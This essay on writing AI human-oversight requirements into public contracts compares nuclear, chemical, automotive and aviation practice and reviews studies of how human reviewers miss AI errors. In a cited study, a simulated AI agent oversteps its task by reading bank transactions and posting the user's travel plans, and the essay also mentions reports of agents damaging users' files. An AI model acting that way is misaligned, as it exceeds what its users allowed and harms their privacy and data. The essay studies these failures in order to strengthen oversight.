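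Both bodies use 30 minutes, but they start counting at different points. ONR counts from when the operator learns of the problem, while the European association counts from the fault itself. If a leak takes eight minutes to set off an alarm, the operator then has 30 minutes under ONR's rule and 22 under the European one. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the same issue with an industry proposal, asking "Less than 30 minutes from what?" in comments published by the NRC (2008).

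That proposal also tried to define "discrete manipulation", a phrase that, according to the proposal, the American Nuclear Society's standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, did not clearly define. The standard allowed at least one minute for each manipulation. The industry suggested that opening two valves and starting a pump should count as one manipulation if all the controls were on one touch screen, and as three if the operator had to switch between screens. Under that definition, a designer could cut two minutes from the calculated response time by grouping the controls, which would probably help the operator as well.

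The industry also wanted to allow very little time for diagnosis, arguing that clear alarms would direct operators straight to the right procedure. NRC staff thought this was unrealistic because a serious failure would set off many alarms.

In 1995 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against using the standard to decide which actions to automate, because the committee could not review the standard's technical basis. It repeated the concern in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). According to GlobalSpec's summary, the 1994 edition set minimum times that a plant's design had to provide. The American Nuclear Society published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in October 2024. Its stated scope is criteria and methods for calculating, validating and tracking time requirements.

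### Testing every crew

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) relies less on standard times, partly because engineers validated those in ANSI/ANS-58.8 on analog controls. Under the guidance, the plant should estimate how long an action takes and then time all its crews performing it in a realistic simulator. The crews may use only the alarms and displays that would still work during the accident, and the analysis must assume the smallest crew the plant's rules allow.

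To pass, the crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose operators have 20 minutes, the estimate is 10 minutes and the margin is 5. Four crews take 6, 7, 8 and 17 minutes. Their average of 9.5 minutes is acceptable, but the plant fails because the slowest crew needs 22 minutes with the margin included.

The plant can set the margin at the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the crews cannot pass, the plant has to change its design or procedures, and the NRC tells it to consider automation. Even if they pass, the plant must keep checking whether operators can do the task, because equipment, procedures and training change.

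Some plants have tried to rely on operators without this evidence. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Salem plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for switching the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. The new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that would make the job hardest, and Salem's analysis left out mistakes that might slow the crew. The NRC found that Salem had not justified the change.

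Regulators do not always require automation, even when they expect it to be more reliable. *Item B-17* describes a 1982 analysis in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that trained operators under high stress would fail about once in 100 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The NRC estimated that automating more actions across the industry would cost $72 million. In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

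### Feasible or reliable?

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975 damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring plants to separate such systems, for instance with a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours. Some plants instead planned to have workers operate valves and switches by hand, often without the NRC's approval. In 2002 the agency told the industry that these unapproved actions broke the rule.

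The NRC started to write a new rule for such actions but abandoned it. In 2007 it published the criteria as guidance for its staff in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), which is still the edition on its website.

NUREG-1852 distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions, which most AI oversight clauses do not. An action is feasible if someone can complete it in the time available, so one success in three attempts is enough. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. An override button lets a caseworker reverse an AI system's decision, but it does not show that caseworkers reverse incorrect decisions often enough to be reliable.

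A plant has to time workers as they carry out the action, or as much of it as they safely can. The guidance warns against choosing the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare. Even a fair demonstration will probably be faster than the same job in a fire, where workers may face smoke, noise, locked doors or a stiff valve.

The NRC asked a panel of six experts to work through examples and estimate how much longer workers would need in a real fire than in a demonstration. In one demonstration, two workers and the control room staff took 24 minutes to protect a cooling system. The experts went through each step and added time for delays that the demonstration could not include. On average they added about half the original time, and the highest estimate nearly doubled it. After also allowing for mistakes, the panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated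 time, or 48 minutes in this example.

The factor of two comes from expert judgment rather than from timing workers in fires, and the NRC did not make it mandatory. Under the guidance, a plant whose workers are too slow can store tools closer to the valve or assign more people, and then test again. If they are still too slow, the plant has to protect the equipment another way, such as with fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. One plant's evaluation under these criteria, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment that workers would have to operate.

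### What an operator's response is worth in a chemical plant

Chemical companies often estimate how likely a human action is to fail. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and how likely each safeguard is to fail, and an operator's response to an alarm can count as a safeguard. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether to give a response one "credit", which means assuming that it fails one time in ten.

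Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the same figure as a dividing line. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims an alarm and its operator reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten must manage that alarm more strictly than ordinary ones, with extra documentation, training and testing. If it claims more than ten, it must treat the sensor, alarm, operator and operator's equipment as a safety system under a much more demanding standard, BS EN 61511.

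Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling fails once every ten years. A relief valve prevents an explosion 99 times out of 100, which leaves one explosion every 1,000 years. The company wants no more than one every 100,000 years, so it needs to reduce the risk by another factor of 100. It plans to install an automatic shutdown system.

| | Without operator credit | With operator credit |
|---|---|---|
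| Cooling failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the operator fails to respond correctly | Not counted | 0.1 |
| Highest acceptable chance that the shutdown system fails | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Explosions per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

With the credit, the company can install a shutdown system that fails ten times as often. If operators miss half of these alarms, the plant can expect an explosion every 20,000 years, five times as often as the company intended. The company saves money by assuming that its operators are reliable, which is a reason to make it prove that they are. Logerot asks in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time.

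The alarm qualifies for the credit only if it is independent of whatever caused the problem. In a worked example from the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, an operator fails to switch away from a storage tank that is running low. The low-level alarm attached to the level gauge the operator relies on gets no credit, because it is part of the cause. An alarm from a separate safety sensor may count, since it leaves the operator more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. The consultancy also recommends describing the response in a troubleshooting guide.

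The operator also needs enough time and the physical ability to act. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) warns that operators are almost always busy with something else when an alarm sounds. A company that wants credit for the operator's response therefore has reasons to install separate sensors, remove nuisance alarms and write a specific response for each important alarm. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* recommends recording the signal that prompts the operator, the time allowed and the probability of success. Someone can then check each one against the real plant.

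### Drivers who have to take over

The problem is harder for carmakers because a driver with nothing to do may stop paying attention. Two United Nations regulations, which many countries use to approve new cars, set different conditions depending on whether the human or the system is driving.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. The warning must escalate within four seconds. The regulation also covers drivers who do not respond. In that case the car can begin slowing to a stop ten seconds after the demand, or earlier if there is a severe failure.

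The car also has to check beforehand that the driver could take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If the driver seems unavailable, the car must give a warning, then issue a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. A tester could check this by sitting still with closed eyes and timing the car's response. Mercedes-Benz, whose Drive Pilot was the first system approved under the regulation, put a camera in front of the driver to make these checks.

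Some drivers need more than the ten seconds Regulation 157 allows for taking back control. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when they felt ready, without an emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Under the regulation, the slowest would probably have found the car already braking, so the automatic stop matters more than the exact time limit.

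UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. Older rules for steering assistance only required the car to detect whether the driver was holding the wheel. Carmakers could do this with a sensor that measured small forces on the steering, and some drivers fooled it by hanging a weight on the wheel. In 2018 US regulators ordered a company to stop selling one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy.

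Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor where the driver is looking as well. As first adopted, it requires a warning after the driver has looked away for no more than five seconds at normal driving speeds. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate and the car eventually brings itself to a stop. After repeated or prolonged lapses, the system must stay unavailable until the car is restarted. A steering sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking, so carmakers need a camera or something similar. Since July 2026 the EU has also required all new cars, with or without steering assistance, to warn distracted drivers.

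These rules created a market for driver-monitoring cameras by specifying what the car must detect and how quickly. But a camera measures where a driver is looking, and a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else.

### Four seconds in a Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

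Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise this as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar problem, and respond correctly within about four seconds, as US certification guidance allowed. Boeing therefore rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating allowed the system to depend on a single sensor. Boeing had in effect counted the pilots as a safeguard and built less protection into the aircraft, as the chemical company did with its shutdown system.

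Boeing had evidence that the number was too low. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and the pilot had called the result "catastrophic".

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board explained that Boeing's tests had not exposed the problem because its simulator reproduced the stabiliser's unwanted movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, that failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and the first flight's crew had no information about MCAS in their manuals. Salem's simulator had a similar gap, and NRC staff had warned in 2008 that a cascade of alarms would delay diagnosis.

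The board asked the Federal Aviation Administration to make Boeing consider how all the cockpit alerts would affect the pilots' response, and to require design changes, procedures or training where pilots might not act as the company assumed. It did not recommend another number to replace the four seconds, but it did recommend better methods for validating such assumptions on other aircraft.

Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and switch off if they disagreed. MCAS now activates only once for each high-nose event, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the control column. The new design depends much less on how quickly pilots react. Pilots also have to train for the failure in a simulator.

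### Which conditions work for reviewing AI outputs?

The benefits office could use the nuclear time test almost unchanged. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read a file properly and her workload leaves her two, she can't review it carefully, and the office can know this without measuring her accuracy. The office could also copy the NRC's practice of testing ordinary staff under realistic conditions and looking at the slowest or weakest performers as well as the average.

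Having information that is independent of the AI system is just as important. A caseworker who relies on the system's summary is in the same position as the operator whose alarm depended on the faulty gauge. She needs the original documents, or at least a check that does not come from the same model.

The biggest difference is that an AI system's mistakes usually don't trigger an alarm. An operator waits for a signal and then follows a procedure, whereas a caseworker has to search every file for an error that is usually not there, because a wrong refusal may look just like a correct one. Without an alarm, the "time available" also has no obvious starting point. A supplier can add warnings, such as for a missing document, but they will catch only the kinds of error it anticipated, and caseworkers may trust the unflagged cases more than they should. Nor should a supplier use the chemical industry's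 figure of one failure in ten, which applies when an alarm has sounded and the operator knows what to do.

Success is also harder to define. An observer can see whether a worker closed the right valve, but two experienced caseworkers may disagree about a claim, so the office would need test cases with answers that its experts accept. But the office decides 600 claims a day, while a reactor's cooling might fail once in ten years. It can therefore measure how well its reviewers perform instead of estimating it from simulators and expert panels.

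The usual fallback also does not work well for the benefits office. A nuclear plant can automate a task when its operators fail the test, but the office added a person because it did not trust the automation. If its reviewers fail, the office has to hire more of them, give the software fewer decisions or stop using the software. Its closest equivalent to a car slowing to a stop is to hold back each refusal until someone has read the file, though a new claimant goes without money in the meantime.

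## What happened when buyers gave other vague terms a test?

Public buyers have often had to turn a vague quality into something they could test in a product. The US government did this for "safe" cars in the 1960s, "accessible" software from 2001 and "meaningful use" of electronic health records from 2011. In all three cases public money depended on the test, and suppliers changed what they built. The changes varied widely in how much they helped drivers, disabled users and patients.

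### Safe cars

*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the U.S. government from buying cars for its own use unless they had "reasonable passenger safety devices". "Reasonable" is as vague as "appropriate", but the law also required GSA to publish standards for the devices within a year. GSA, which would write the AI clause six decades later, issued 17 standards in June 1965. Some were very short, and *Padded instrument panel and visors for automotive vehicles* (1965) fills a single page. The standards took effect in late September 1966, giving carmakers about 15 months to prepare.

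One of the standards dealt with the steering column, which could crush a driver's chest in a head-on crash. In the version of the test that later applied to all cars, a block representing the driver's body hits the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour, and the force on its chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds. Any design that passes is allowed, and carmakers used columns that absorb the energy of the impact. According to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), the industry had been researching such columns for more than eight years when the rule for all cars came up. All General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had one that would pass.

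GSA's tests soon influenced the rules for cars sold to the public. President Johnson signed a general vehicle safety law on 9 September 1966, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The new regulator proposed its steering column rule that December and adopted it in February. It could move this quickly because GSA had already done much of the drafting. Of the 22 original standards that Bunch and Kubacki list, 16 drew at least partly on GSA's.

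Cars became safer. GAO's *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards* (1976) used accident records from North Carolina and New York. It found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars from the 1966 to 1968 model years than in older ones, and 25% to 30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. In a related presentation, Kahane reported that energy-absorbing steering columns reduced an unbelted driver's risk of death by 12.1%.

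It is much harder to say how much of this came from the government's purchasing. GAO's first group includes 1966 models, which largely predate GSA's standards, and by then about 30 states required front seat belts in new cars. Kahane counted equipment that carmakers fitted before any federal rule required it. The general rules also took effect only 15 months after the purchasing ones, which left little time for purchasing to have an effect of its own. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) examined crashes from 1975 to 1978 and linked the general rules to about 37,000 fewer deaths. The purchasing law's clearest contribution was probably a set of written tests that a regulator could adopt within months.

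GSA's power as a buyer was limited, partly because Congress capped the price of a government sedan at $1,500. Safety equipment made cars more expensive, and some carmakers stopped bidding. In *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, a trade column hostile to the new rules, Walberg (1968) reported that only American Motors had bid on an order for 3,177 sedans. GSA normally received three or four bids.

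The tests also became outdated. In 1970 the regulator proposed a steering wheel test at 20 miles per hour with a lower force limit, but it dropped the proposal after carmakers objected that no data supported the change. GAO found little or no further improvement in 1971 to 1973 models, although the new standards for those years cost about $850 million. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to "again" issue advanced standards for government cars, which suggests that GSA had stopped asking for more than the law required of everyone. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2002) still contains the phrase "reasonable passenger safety devices".

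### Accessible software

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to use technology that gives disabled people access to information "comparable" to everyone else's. The first binding standards took effect in 2001. In 2017 the U.S. Access Board, which writes the standards, adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0, published by the international body that sets web standards. Since January 2018, agencies have had to meet 38 of the WCAG "success criteria," each of which a page either meets or fails. For example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, which a tester can measure in seconds.

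Suppliers responded with captions, keyboard controls, descriptions of images and a great deal of paperwork. A supplier usually fills in a template from an industry association, stating whether its product "supports", "partially supports" or "does not support" each criterion. Nobody outside the company has to check the answers, and "partially supports" can mean that one button lacks a label or that most of the product is unusable. Agencies have complained that the completed templates are inconsistent or unreliable, according to GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*.

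The 60 agencies in the latest assessment scored an average of 1.96 out of 5 for conformance, and only 37% of their most viewed public web pages fully met the standards. The U.S. Access Board said in *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) that the government continues to fall short of its legal obligations.

In the assessment, 48% of agencies almost always put accessibility requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% almost always verified what the supplier delivered, and about a quarter rarely or never did. Agencies that were better at testing and repairing their technology had noticeably more accessible technology, while better purchasing practices made no noticeable difference. These figures are self-reported and show only a correlation. Many of the defects were basic, such as low contrast or images with no description, and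 an agency could have found them before accepting the product.

A high score can also mean that an agency tested very little. Agencies tested 4% of their hardware, and 83% of what they tested passed. They tested 25% of their electronic documents, and 38% of those passed. GSA warns that agencies often report higher conformance when they test a narrower selection. An agency could therefore raise its score by testing only the products it expected to pass. GSA also advises against comparing the latest results with the previous year's, when Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment* put the figure for popular public websites at 23%, because fewer agencies took part in the later assessment.

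Even a page that meets every criterion may be hard to use. Power, Freire, Petrie and Swallow (2012) asked 32 blind people to do tasks on 16 websites. The participants ran into 1,383 problems, and the WCAG 2.0 criteria covered only about half of them. An agency could find many of the others by watching disabled people use a product before releasing it, but no more than 17% of agencies do this for any one type of technology. The criteria are also old. WCAG 2.0 dates from 2008, and new versions published in 2018 and 2023 added criteria, including some for touch screens.

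Section 508 binds agencies instead of suppliers, so it is closer to a pure buying rule than the car standards are. But many suppliers have another reason to improve their products, because they also sell to companies and universities that can face disability discrimination lawsuits. GSA measured how far agencies are from the standard, but it did not compare software sold to the government with similar software sold elsewhere, so we can't tell from its figures whether agencies would be even further from the standard without Section 508.

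### Meaningful use of health records

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money for making "meaningful use" of certified electronic health records. The American Hospital Association (2017) put the programme's size at $27 billion. Congress mentioned electronic prescribing, exchanging data and reporting on quality, and left the health department to work out the rest. The department set thresholds in stages. These are some of the first ones for doctors, which applied from 2011:

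| Activity | Threshold | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering medication | At least one order entered by computer for more than 30% of patients on medication | Whether the screen was easy to use |
| Prescribing | More than 40% of eligible prescriptions sent electronically | Whether the prescriptions were right |
| Informing patients | A summary within three business days for more than 50% of visits | Whether patients could understand it |
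| Sharing data | One test of exchanging data with another provider | Whether the test worked |

Suppliers built order screens, prescription links and patient portals to match, along with reports that calculated each doctor's percentages. The share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic record, on a fairly strict definition of "basic", rose from about 9% in 2008 to about 84% in 2015.

Adler-Milstein and Jha separated the programme's effect from the general spread of computers by comparing hospitals that could receive the money with hospitals that could not. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), annual adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% among eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% among ineligible ones. These increases of 11 and 3.2 percentage points suggest that the programme added nearly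 8 points a year.

This is better evidence than exists for cars or accessible software, though the ineligible hospitals were mostly specialised, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, and may have had less use for the same products. It also doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the thresholds, because hospitals got both at once. A payment just for installing a certified record might have raised adoption as much. Higher adoption also doesn't show that patients received better care. When the study came out, Jha wrote, "Now the hard part: using them to improve care," as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Researchers HITECH Act was a driving force behind EHR adoption*.

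Many doctors disliked the record systems they got. Hill, Sears and Melanson (2013) observed emergency doctors at a community hospital spending 43% of their time entering data and 28% with patients. The researchers estimated that a doctor would make nearly 4,000 clicks in a busy ten-hour shift. A few years later, Melnick and colleagues surveyed 870 US doctors, who gave their record systems an average of 45.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, a failing grade.

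Neither study shows that the thresholds caused the clicking. Doctors also enter data for billing, and a supplier can design a slow screen whether or not there are thresholds. But the thresholds did require doctors to record particular facts in particular fields, and a product that needed ten clicks to record a fact counted the same as one that needed two.

The government tried to improve usability through its 2014 rules, which required suppliers to follow a user-centred design process and publish their usability test results to have certain functions certified. Ratwani and colleagues (2015) examined the reports of 41 suppliers and found that 63% had tested with fewer than the recommended 15 participants. A third had not stated which design process they used, although the rules required it. All of these products had still been certified, and the rules set no minimum score for usability.

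Data exchange had the weakest test. A doctor had to try once to send information to another provider, and a failed attempt counted. The government dropped this measure after two years and later required actual exchanges for a share of patients who moved between providers. Still, Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2017) found that in 2015 fewer than 30% of hospitals could find, send, receive and integrate outside records electronically. Technical standards and commercial incentives were both part of the problem, since a hospital or supplier may keep more customers if its records are hard to move. Congress prohibited "information blocking" in 2016, and two years later the health department renamed the programme "Promoting Interoperability".

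The second stage set a stricter threshold, requiring more than 5% of a doctor's patients to view, download or send their records online. Doctors objected that they could not control what patients did, and in 2015 the government temporarily reduced the requirement to one patient.

At least one supplier, eClinicalWorks, allegedly cheated on its certification. Certified software had to be able to retrieve standard codes for any drug, but the US Department of Justice alleged that the company had programmed in only the 16 codes it needed for the test. In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle the department's claims. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

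### Secure computers and the Orange Book

In computer security, evaluations could not keep up with products. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published graded criteria for "trusted" computers, known as the Orange Book. A class C2 system, for example, had to control which users could open which files and keep a record of what users did. Government evaluators decided whether each product qualified. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised the evaluators for doing much of this work after the supplier had built the product, which delayed its release. Many customers would connect their computers to networks, but none of the computers the evaluators had rated included network software, and adding it formally voided the rating.

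From 1987, agencies handling national security information had to move to systems rated C2 under the Orange Book, a policy known as "C2 by '92". In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) counts only six completed evaluations in 1992 and a peak of 17 in 1994. Evaluators demanded so many design documents that suppliers hired people to write them. These documents satisfied the evaluators, but programmers didn't work from them. By the late 1990s it was clear that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book before publication, gives it some credit because most large suppliers had their operating systems evaluated and the features that C2 required are now common, though suppliers might have added them anyway. He concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how the industry built its products.

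### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any target, usually quoting the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Descriptions of images on websites are a simple example. If nobody rewards companies for writing them, the ones that do are mostly those that care about blind users, and their websites are probably easier to use in other ways too. Counting the descriptions would then be a reasonable way to find an accessible website. Once a contract depends on the count, a supplier can have its software label every picture "image". A simple automated checker will find the text and pass the page, even though the page is no more useful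 to a blind person than before. WCAG requires a description to serve the same purpose as the picture, so a human tester would fail the page, but human testers cost more and many agencies don't use them.

The steering column test worked much better because the cheapest way to pass it was to build a column that absorbed the impact, which also protected real drivers. The test reproduced the event the buyer was worried about, so carmakers had little to gain from a trick. However, the test gave them no reason to protect anyone at 25 miles per hour.

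The drug codes were easier to fake because suppliers could find out in advance which ones they would need. If testers had picked 16 codes at random on the day, a supplier would have needed a working drug database to be confident of passing. The test of data exchange measured only an attempt, so a doctor could pass without exchanging anything.

It also matters whether anyone checks the supplier's answers. US carmakers certify their own cars, much as software companies fill in their own accessibility reports. But the car regulator buys and tests some models, and if one fails, the carmaker may have to recall every car of that model. An agency that accepts software based on the supplier's report has no comparable check. Self-certification can work if the supplier expects someone to test a sample and act on a failure.

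Goodhart's law is a reason to keep some general wording alongside the test. In the eClinicalWorks case, the certification criteria required software to handle any drug code, but the test covered only 16. The government could therefore argue that the company had broken the rules even though its product passed. If the rules had required correct answers only for those 16 codes, software that handled no others would have complied. This supports Thomas's advice to pair vague wording with precise examples.

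The benefits office's test, which checks the access log for opened documents and a recorded reason, has a similar weakness. A supplier could make the software open every document when a caseworker selects a claim and offer her a prewritten reason to accept. The log might then show the right sequence in all 200 cases, even though all the documents in each file were opened in the same second.

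## How can human oversight be written so that a test can fail it?

The benefits office's log test counted opened documents instead of caught mistakes, so a supplier could pass it without providing effective oversight. A better test would measure the reviewers' detection rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that they catch. Recent experiments show some of the factors that raise or lower that rate, and a contract should specify those factors.

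### Why reviewers miss errors

In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He argued that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Experiments published in 2026 found more mixed results for human reviewers, but they support his demand for evidence because the results depend heavily on the task and on what the reviewer sees.

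*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall. But about 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

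Half of the images had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI. Their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. This was a small study of one task. The 7% also leaves out mistakes the experts would have made anyway, which a detection rate includes.

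Seeing the AI's answer may help people least when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

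Written explanations may not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI's predictions more often when they were given an explanation, largely because they followed more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A contract that requires the system to "explain its output" could therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them more accurate.

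*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who review default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and the assistant prevented more errors than it caused. This may be because the work consists of separate requirements that a reviewer can check one at a time.

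A person supervising an AI agent has to judge its actions as well as its answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

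| How people supervised the agent | Share of the seven extra actions that went ahead |
|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 40% |
| Decided only the actions that an AI model passed to them | 46% |
| Set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 60% |

The first group was fully in the loop but still let through two in five of the extra actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions the system asked about. People in all three groups reported having a lot of control, so a buyer should not accept reviewers' confidence as proof of oversight.

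These figures probably overstate how many real mistakes people missed. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed it. Yan also added people to the third group without random assignment, which makes comparisons with the other groups weaker.

### When checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a more basic objection to human review, using the police as their example. An older policing tool produced a score or a possible face match, and an officer decided whether it made sense given everything else the officer knew, without having to check the tool's workings. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, writes the summary or assessment that an analyst would otherwise have written.

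To find an error in that summary, the reviewer has to know the correct analysis already or work it out from the evidence. The software then saves her little time, but if she skips this step she has not really checked the summary. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot have both the full time savings and meaningful review. They want police forces to pause operational use of these models until researchers have worked out how to evaluate them for particular policing tasks.

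The argument is strong for judgments about a whole file but weaker for individual facts. A caseworker might take ten minutes to find the relevant payslip in a 60-page file, but only a few seconds to confirm the amount if the software links to the page. However, she cannot tell from this check what the summary left out.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People might do better or worse, but nothing on the page would alert them to a missing sentence either.

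A buyer that cares about omissions therefore has to pay someone to read the original documents, at least for a sample of cases, and should not count that reading time as a saving.

### Nine conditions in place of one phrase

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Finland, gives public buyers a starting list of requirements in five groups: explanations, human control, users' competence and workload, accountability, and limits on how the system changes over time. A buyer can turn each item into a mandatory requirement, a criterion for scoring bids, or a condition of acceptance. For human control, for example, the buyer has to name the decisions that need a person's approval, the ways to override or suspend the system, and who has the right to use them.

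The taxonomy is conceptual, and Abbasi and colleagues leave testing it to future work. It can help a buyer find what a contract has left out, but it lacks thresholds, so the buyer still has to add them. The paper's sample clause requires that a human can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The "confirm all" button would satisfy that clause if it came with an override and a log.

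Most of the conditions below need work from both sides, which a phrase like "human in the loop" hides.

| Condition | What the supplier builds | What the buyer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need approval | A lock on each of those decisions until a reviewer acts | A list of the decisions, and cover when reviewers are away |
| Information shown | Original documents, with a link from each stated fact to its source | Access to records held in other systems |
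| Maximum caseload | A queue that stops giving a reviewer cases at the limit | Enough reviewers to clear the queue |
| Competence | Practice cases and training on the product's known weaknesses | Staff who can decide the cases without the software |
| Authority to override | A way to change a result that is as quick as approving it | Written authority, and no targets that punish disagreement |
| Time to stop | A stop control that works within a set time | Someone on duty who is allowed to use it |
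| Logs | A record of what the reviewer opened, decided and changed | Someone who reads the record and follows it up |
| Detection rate | A way to put test cases in the normal queue without affecting real people | Experts who agree on the right answers |
| Remedy | Repairs by a set date | A contract manager who is prepared to withhold payment |

Adding approval points can weaken oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command instead of what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found related difficulties among software practitioners and recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. A contract should therefore reserve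 approval for decisions that matter and require the prompt to state the effect, such as "deletes 340 files permanently".

A maximum caseload is a better safeguard against one-second approvals than a minimum review time. A reviewer can meet a minimum by opening a file and waiting, and the minimum wastes time on easy cases. A maximum caseload lets her finish easy cases quickly and spend longer on hard ones. The supplier can enforce the limit in the review queue, and the buyer can calculate how many reviewers to hire before signing the contract.

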